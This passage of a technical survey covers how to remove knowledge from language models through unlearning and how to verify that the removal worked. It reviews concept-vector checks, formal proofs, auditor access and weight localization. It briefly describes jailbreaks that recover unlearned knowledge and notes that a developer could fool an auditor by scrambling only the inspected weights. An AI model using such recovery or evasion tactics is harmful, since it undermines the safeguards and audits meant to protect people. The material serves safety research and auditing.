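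*zkUnlearner* (2025) follows Thudi and colleagues' suggestion of verifying the process. It uses cryptography to prove, without revealing the data, that a developer carried out an unlearning procedure, and it includes defenses against two known kinds of forging. Such a proof would establish little if the procedure were gradient difference, because so much knowledge survives it. It would establish more if the developer had retrained the model without a certain news story, though other stories may contain the same facts.

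### Looking for a concept in the weights

Parameter-level checks test whether the knowledge remains in the model's weights. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this called ConceptVectors. It covers 285 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, in two language models, LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B. For each concept, it specifies one value vector, a vector of weights that an MLP block adds to the residual stream in varying amounts.

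To see what a value vector $v$ contributes, the researchers multiply it by the model's output matrix $E$. The result, $Ev$, has a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the vector promotes most. For one vector in layer 20 of LLaMA, they include "Harry", "Hog", "Vol" and "wand". Each model has 352,256 value vectors, so the researchers narrowed them down in three steps:

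1. They ranked the vectors in each layer by average score and dropped 30 percent of them.
2. They had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector's 200 top tokens expressed a single concept, then reviewed the best ones by hand.
3. They added random noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the model's answers about the concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar.

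The last step eliminated about a fifth of the candidates in LLaMA and a quarter of those in OLMo.

They then applied several unlearning methods, along with a baseline called Needle, which adds noise to the concept vector, then applies gradient ascent to that vector alone. The table gives their results for LLaMA. Token overlap is the number of tokens on the vector's top-token lists both before and after unlearning, divided by the number on either list. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, where 1 means identical.

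| Method | Token overlap | Distance the vector moved | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with a retain term, second MLP matrices only | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, with a meaningless new answer | 0.725 | 0.398 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, with the old answer suppressed | 0.813 | 0.266 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
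| Needle | 0.022 | 6.429 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference and NPO greatly changed what the model wrote but hardly affected the concept vectors, even when NPO could change only the matrices that contain them. The researchers' other measurements imply that a typical concept vector in LLaMA has a length of about 1.2, so gradient difference moved it by less than half a percent of that length. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. The noise test supports this conclusion because it showed that the model uses these vectors when it answers.

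Needle, by contrast, almost completely erased the concept from the vector, yet the model's answers about the concept changed less than after any other method. Hong and colleagues think other weights probably hold information about the concept too. A model can therefore pass this check and still retain much of the knowledge the method was meant to remove. Needle also did nearly as much damage to other concepts as to the target. The gradient ascent that followed the noise may be responsible, because the noise test had selected vectors that could be disrupted without harming other concepts.

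Needle did better in a test with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Hong and colleagues varied the strength of each method on ten concepts that had little in common. In LLaMA, Needle could keep the score for jailbroken answers about the target concept at 0.05 or less while scores for other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. When fine-tuning methods did the same damage to other concepts, jailbreaks could recover much more about the target. In OLMo, MEMIT's broader change seems to have worked better, perhaps because several vectors held the concept.

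Hong and colleagues also suggest that jailbreaks work by reactivating the concept vectors. After unlearning with gradient difference, two jailbreak prompts raised the vectors' average activation from 2.14 to about 3.1. But the same prompts also raised it in the original model, from 2.50 to between 3.3 and 3.6, where there was no unlearning to undo. A jailbreak in a less widely used language lowered it in all the models.

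A check of this kind can be no more reliable than the localization it depends on. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this circularity by planting the knowledge themselves, which isn't possible when checking an ordinary model. The noise test reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because it shows only that a vector contributes to an answer, which doesn't mean the knowledge is stored there.

The choice of layers adds to the doubt. Scoring vectors by the words they promote favors those that help produce the answer, and Hong and colleagues kept only vectors from the middle and upper layers, 12 to 27 in LLaMA. Guo and colleagues located the lookup of athletes' sports in layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. If some concept vectors only help produce an answer after it has been looked up, damaging them is another form of suppression. A method that removed the knowledge from earlier layers might leave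 the concept vectors intact with nothing to activate them, and it would fail the check even though it had worked. The researchers' attacks all used prompts, so their results don't show which case applies.

Hong and colleagues examined only MLP blocks, and only concepts for which they found a clear vector, so their check doesn't cover everything a developer might want to remove. A dishonest developer who knew which vectors an auditor would inspect could also scramble those and leave the rest intact. Similarly, a probe may miss a fact that is still in the network but stored in a form the probe can't read.

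### Proof over a region of inputs

Because testing has limits, Uddin and colleagues prove how an edited network behaves on every input in a region. They convert the network's weights to exact fractions and have an automated solver search for an input on which the removed skill still works. If the solver proves that none exists, the skill is gone throughout the region. They use the same method to prove that another skill survives.

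Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. For larger networks, the researchers instead calculate guaranteed limits on the output. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so does $\rho(x)$, so an output of $2\rho(x) - 3$ must lie between −3 and −1 and can never exceed zero. Any claim proved from these limits is true, but the limits are sometimes too loose to prove every true claim.

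The networks are tiny. The exact method handled a transformer with two attention heads, vectors of 8 numbers and sequences of six tokens. Its proof covers every possible sequence and disturbances of up to 0.016 in the numbers that represent the tokens. With vectors of 12 numbers, the solver ran out of time once the researchers included disturbances.

The method based on limits scaled to a two-layer transformer with 64-number vectors, for disturbances of up to 0.009. Replacing one token with another changes those vectors by at least 2.94, over 300 times as much, so robustness to disturbances of this size doesn't imply robustness to a reworded prompt.

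Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires skills with exact definitions, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Nobody has an exact rule for whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

Even here, localization was harder in the larger transformer. In the smaller one, the researchers found a removable circuit of one attention head and three MLP neurons. In the larger one, they found no set of heads and neurons that they could remove separately, so they blocked attention at particular positions instead.

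They also measured how much the part of the input relevant to the removed skill could still affect the output. In one small network whose skills were entangled, an edit provably kept the output below the threshold, so the skill counted as removed under the chosen definition. But the influence of that part of the input fell only from 63 to 10, so the output still depended heavily on it.

Even a proof that covered every possible input wouldn't rule out recovery by retraining. In the three-weight network, it takes one line to prove that readout A outputs zero for every input once $a$ is zero, yet retraining $a$ undoes this. A certificate establishes that

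$$g_{\theta'}(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in R,$$

where $g_{\theta'}$ is the skill's output with the edited weights $\theta'$ and $R$ is the region. Retraining changes the weights to $\theta' + \Delta$, which makes a different network that the proof doesn't cover. Researchers might extend such proofs to all small changes $\Delta$. They couldn't extend them to unlimited retraining, because a network can always learn the skill again from scratch.

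### Which checks an outside auditor could run

| Check | Access needed | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and known attacks | Outputs | These attempts failed | Other prompts, and knowledge still in the weights |
| Comparison with a clean model | Outputs of both models | No difference on the measures used | Other differences |
| Relearning test | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and some of the removed data | This retraining did not recover the knowledge | Better settings and more data |
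| Inspection of located weights | Weights before and after the change | Those weights no longer express the concept | Other copies, and whether the site was right |
| Probe | Internal activations | This probe could not read the knowledge | Other forms of the same knowledge |
| Proof over a region | Weights and an exact definition of the skill | The skill is absent for every input in the region | Inputs outside it, and retraining |
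| Audit of the process | Training records or a cryptographic proof | The developer ran the stated procedure | Whether that procedure removes the knowledge |

An auditor who can use only a chatbot's public interface is mostly limited to prompting. If the developer has released the weights, the auditor can also retrain the model, inspect it and train probes on it. Measuring how much a weight has changed requires the original model, and only the developer can supply the training records.

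The EDPB wants data protection authorities to consider what someone with direct access to a model could extract, as well as what users can obtain through queries. Authorities may demand more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only employees can use. Ideally they should check the developer's documentation, including who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the documentation doesn't confirm that the developer took effective measures, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

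The opinion is about whether a model counts as anonymous, not about individual deletion requests, and its examples of attacks to test don't include retraining. Shrishak does address deletion requests, and considers it effective to delete the model and retrain it without the person's data, but thinks approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. Shrishak's report doesn't necessarily reflect the board's position. Retraining takes less computation if developers train separate models on separate portions of the data and combine their answers, because a deletion request then requires retraining only one of them. An auditor could check either procedure from the training records, but neither helps with a large model that a developer has already trained on everything at once.

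Even an auditor with such a model's weights would struggle to check a single deletion request. If someone asked to have only one phone number removed, there would be no other removed facts to retrain on, so the auditor would have to retrain on other people's details, as Boglioni and colleagues did. The auditor would also need a copy of the number to recognize it if it came back.

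## What a localization method would have to deliver

An auditor with a reliable map of a model's weights could check a deletion request by inspecting the place where the phone number used to be. Nobody has such a map. Part of the dispute over whether one would help comes from people wanting different things from it, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another. There are five requirements that a localization method could pass or fail:

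1. Prediction: it picks the support that gives the best outcome, beating a random support and a fixed layer with equally many weights.
2. Completeness: it finds every copy of the knowledge and every route by which the model reaches it.
3. Separation: it distinguishes the target from other knowledge that uses the same weights.
4. Durability: its results stay valid while the weights change.
5. Scale: it works on knowledge that large models picked up in ordinary training.

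### Predicting the best support

Qian and colleagues give a definition of what a support is worth. Fix the loss, the optimizer, the order of the training examples and the number of steps $T$, and let the optimizer change only the weights in $S$. The value of $S$ is the score of the resulting model,

$$V(S) = J(\theta_T^{S}),$$

and the best support is the one with the highest value among all those within a given budget of weights. Nobody can find it by brute force. Even comparing five supports at each of five points in a 200-step run brings the total computation to 16 times that of the run alone.

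A tester can still measure how much of the possible improvement over a baseline a method achieves:

$$\frac{V(S_{\text{method}}) - V(S_{\text{baseline}})}{V(S_{\text{best}}) - V(S_{\text{baseline}})},$$

where $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best support anyone has found. A score of 1 matches that support, and 0 is no better than the baseline. Datta and colleagues' results on biographical texts in GPT-2 XL show how hard a fixed layer is to beat. With the best fixed layer as the baseline and layers chosen by trial for each fact as the best support, causal tracing scores $(68.9 - 82.6)/(89.0 - 82.6)$, or about −2.1. On CounterFact, the fixed layer left only 1.3 points to gain.

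For unlearning, Qian and colleagues' Intervention Score comes closest to passing, but the evidence is mixed. It barely beat a random support on TOFU. On LACUNA, with late swaps allowed, it had a higher average score than each of three rival methods with NPO and with SimNPO, but several methods beat it with gradient difference. The score predicts the effect of an update rather than looking for the storage site, so a method could pass this test without localizing anything. Developers who want a removal to last should also measure $J$ again after retraining the model.

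### Finding every copy and every route

Many localization methods change one component at a time and observe the effect on the model's answer. An appendix to *Navigating by Old Maps* explains what this can miss. Two components form an OR gate if either one is enough to supply a fact, and an AND gate if the model needs both.

| Arrangement | Knock out one component in a working model | Restore one component in a corrupted model |
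|---|---|---|
| OR gate | The answer survives | The answer returns |
| AND gate | The answer disappears | The answer is still missing |

Causal tracing restores clean vectors in a corrupted run, so it can find both copies of a fact that the model stores twice, but it may overlook components that only work together. Knocking components out can find those components but may miss the duplicate copies, so the researchers run both tests and combine the results.

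Knockout and restoration tests, even used together, can miss components that store a fact if they change only one component at a time. Suppose a model has two copies of a fact and each copy needs two components. Knocking out any one of the four leaves the other copy working, and restoring any one of them doesn't complete a copy, so all four would look unimportant.

To test whether a localization method is complete, a researcher could delete everything it identifies, retrain the model on some of the deleted facts, and then ask about the others in formats the method never used. If the model answers correctly, the method probably missed something.

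The existing evidence is mostly discouraging. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), clamping four suspicious sparse-autoencoder features to zero left the rate of an unwanted behavior at 88 percent. Fine-tuning with the same features clamped reduced it to 0 percent. The paper attributes the first result to redundant pathways, although a poor choice of features could also explain it.

*The Tokens Remember* (2026) says that splitting a subject's name into different tokens may bypass edits that tie a fact to particular layers and to the name's tokens. Removing everything about a person is harder still. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) finds that location-based editors fall short at this, and notes that they typically compute a separate change for each fact. Its own method optimizes the changes for many facts jointly and makes the model forget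 more.

### Separating knowledge that shares weights

To test separation, a researcher needs to know which facts should survive. Ghosal and colleagues first checked whether each fact in a Wikipedia article also appeared in other articles. They then retrained a model without the article and sorted the facts found only there by whether the model could still infer them. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. A method that separates knowledge well should remove only the facts that the retrained model lacks.

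This is difficult for any method that selects whole weights, because one weight can serve many facts. Parameter decomposition uses a finer unit. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction $V_c$ of the incoming vector and writes one direction $U_c$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

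The key $(1, 1)$ produces $(4, 2)$, and the key $(1, -1)$ produces $(2, 4)$. All four weights contribute to both answers, so setting any of them to zero damages both. Subtracting the first piece instead makes the first answer $(0, 0)$ and leaves the second unchanged, because the two keys are perpendicular. If they overlapped, removing one piece would also disturb the other answer.

A matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, so researchers need a rule for choosing. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any one text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also requires the output to stay the same even when an adversary removes the unused pieces in the most damaging way. It decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about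 10,000 active pieces.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of a model that process chosen texts, leaving the rest in one large remainder. They applied this method to a 12-layer model that completes the Python code "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", and found 248 pieces, some specific to one completion. Deleting those pieces completely suppressed either completion and hardly changed predictions on other text. When they decomposed the model using only the two prompts, every deletion had heavy side effects.

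Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write directions of matching pieces, and the model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". This is good evidence that the pieces carry these associations, because the decomposition hadn't been optimized for swaps. But the targets were short memorized sequences, which they consider relatively easy, and they report no relearning test.

CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, was a broader target and harder to separate. In the four-layer model, 1,638 pieces helped process CSS, but many also processed other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't just delete them all. They shortlisted pieces that were rarely active on other text. Deleting one of these could worsen predictions on CSS without changing predictions on other programming languages.

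Editing by hand has so far worked less well than optimization. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one piece to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. These results are stronger evidence against hand editing because the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. However, the adapters also benefited from localization, because they changed the same matrix and the researchers had used the piece's activity to find the training examples.

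Decomposition can also be incomplete, because it favors explanations with few pieces and so can drop a redundant copy. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model with two attention layers that could each copy a number alone. They found no sign of missing copies in the numpy and pandas case, but some preliminary signs in the CSS case. In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, a long enough adversarial search turned up combinations of supposedly unused pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

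Another approach is to train models whose weights do fewer things at once. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. On 20 simple Python tasks, the smallest circuits that could do each task were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Disabling a circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance on its task.

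That test shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that it can be deleted without harming anything else. The four components that close a quoted string have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when each individual weight matters, then checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training therefore helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights still have no simple description.

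Results on broad abilities in ordinary models are uneven. *SCALPEL* (2026) used low-rank changes to remove 24 abilities from a model with a billion weights. Removing translation lowered accuracy on that task from 82.5 to 57.5 percent with no loss of general fluency. Removing language generation lowered accuracy from 100 to 77.8 percent but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 11 to 51. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports better separation for harmful answers. In three models, the weights behind different types of harmful answer overlapped substantially with one another but little with those used for trivia questions. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers may stop a model from writing them without removing the facts it would need to do so.

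### How circuits shift during training

Localization usually describes a model before anyone changes it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026) tests whether that description still applies as training proceeds. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a target task while trying to preserve performance on a second one, usually OpenBookQA's science questions. They repeatedly located the target task's circuit, treating each attention or MLP matrix as a component, and tracked it with three metrics.

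Circuit distance measures how far the circuit has moved. If $I_{ij}$ is the effect on the output of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$, then

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\theta} - I_{ij}^{\theta'} \right|.$$

If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 afterward, the distance is 1.0 before the researchers rescale it to compare tasks.

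Circuit stability measures how consistently the model does the task. The researchers locate the circuit twice, using two random fifths of the data, and calculate how well the two rankings of connections agree. Circuit conflict measures how much the target task interferes with the one to be preserved. The researchers translate both tasks' circuits into logical conditions on the components, and a solver finds the smallest set of conditions that can't all hold at once.

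When all the weights could change, the circuits moved in every case, even for tasks where the model already answered every example correctly. Attention usually moved more than the MLP blocks, and circuits for factual tasks moved less than those for skills. The table gives distances in Mistral-7B, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
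| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The researchers then trained only 800 components, chosen either by locating the circuit or at random. Across five tasks, both methods generally beat training the whole model, but locating the components had no substantial advantage over choosing them at random. On arithmetic, they varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000, and accuracy stayed between 71 and 76 percent with located components and between 72 and 75 percent with random ones. They report that localization works best with 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that is nearly 80 percent of those available.

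In unlearning, localization had a small advantage when the target was knowledge. In the next table, lower scores are better for the target and higher scores are better for OpenBookQA. Random guessing on the biology questions would score 25 percent.

| Target | Components trained | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Hazardous biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
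| Hazardous biology | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% |

The paper calls localization's success on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness" because localization works only where circuits happen to change slowly. That still helps someone who wants to edit or remove facts, and localization does give useful guidance on factual tasks, according to the paper's appendix. However, its advantage over random components was only about two points, and the study included no relearning test.

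The metrics are also harder to interpret for unlearning than for ordinary fine-tuning. Successful removal should change the target's circuit, so a large distance isn't necessarily a bad sign. Less conflict also didn't mean more forgetting, since training the whole model produced the least conflict on the biology questions but removed the least knowledge.

The researchers' remedy is to locate the circuit the model will have after training. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the result, then trained only those components in the original model. This substantially improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the preserved task. It shows how much could be gained by predicting the later circuit, but it isn't yet practical because the developer has to fine-tune the whole model first.

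Gradients may provide a forecast with less computation. Circuits chosen with a gradient-based approximation moved less in later training than those found by learning which connections to remove (a distance of 1.27 versus 1.55 on arithmetic), but accuracy was no better, at 73 versus 74 percent.

A direct test of durability would compare a support chosen at the start with one chosen again partway through. Qian and colleagues did this on a small scale with their late swaps. The swaps brought no gain in six of 12 gradient-difference runs on LACUNA, and the median gain was 0.0025 on a score often around 100. An outdated support may matter more over thousands of successive edits.

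### Natural knowledge in large models

To test the effect of scale, researchers would have to repeat these measurements on facts learned in pretraining, using models of increasing size, and check whether the advantage over random supports grows or shrinks. Tests of layer choice have used models with up to 12 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues' work on fact lookup used models with up to 9 billion. Tests of finer units have used much smaller models. Vigouroux and Sharkey's largest had 85 million weights, not counting those that represent tokens, while the leading models have more than a trillion.

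Decomposing only part of a model makes the gap smaller. The CSS decomposition took about 7 percent of the computation needed to decompose the whole four-layer model. *AI Engram* (2026) proposes splitting a model into unique components in a single forward pass, and one intended use is to change knowledge selectively. Uniqueness would be valuable because current methods can produce different components from different random starts.

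Weight-sparse training is less promising at this scale. It takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect it to produce leading models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate between their activations. Changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. But this changes activations while the model runs and doesn't remove anything from the weights.

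### Which requirements matter for which purpose

| Requirement | Editing | Removal | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Essential for choosing a site | Useful if the score includes retraining | Not needed |
| Completeness | Usually not needed | Essential if attackers can retrain the model | Essential |
| Separation | Essential | Essential | Helps avoid false alarms |
| Durability | Matters over many edits | Matters in long training runs | Requires a fresh search of the altered model |
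| Scale | Needed | Needed | Needed |

An edit can leave old copies of a fact in place as long as the new answer reliably overrides them, so a layer found by trial and error can be good enough even if it doesn't store the fact. But when the goal is removal, an attacker may be able to recover the fact from a single overlooked copy.

However, a developer can remove knowledge without locating it first, by retraining the model without the unwanted data or by distilling a suppressed model into a fresh network. In these cases, complete localization matters only for verifying the removal.

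Errors are also hardest to notice in verification. A developer who picks a poor site for an edit sees the edit fail, but an auditor whose method misses a copy of the knowledge gets the same result as if no copies were left. Before trusting that result, the auditor would need to know how often the method finds copies that researchers have planted in models of similar size, including copies that only work in combination.
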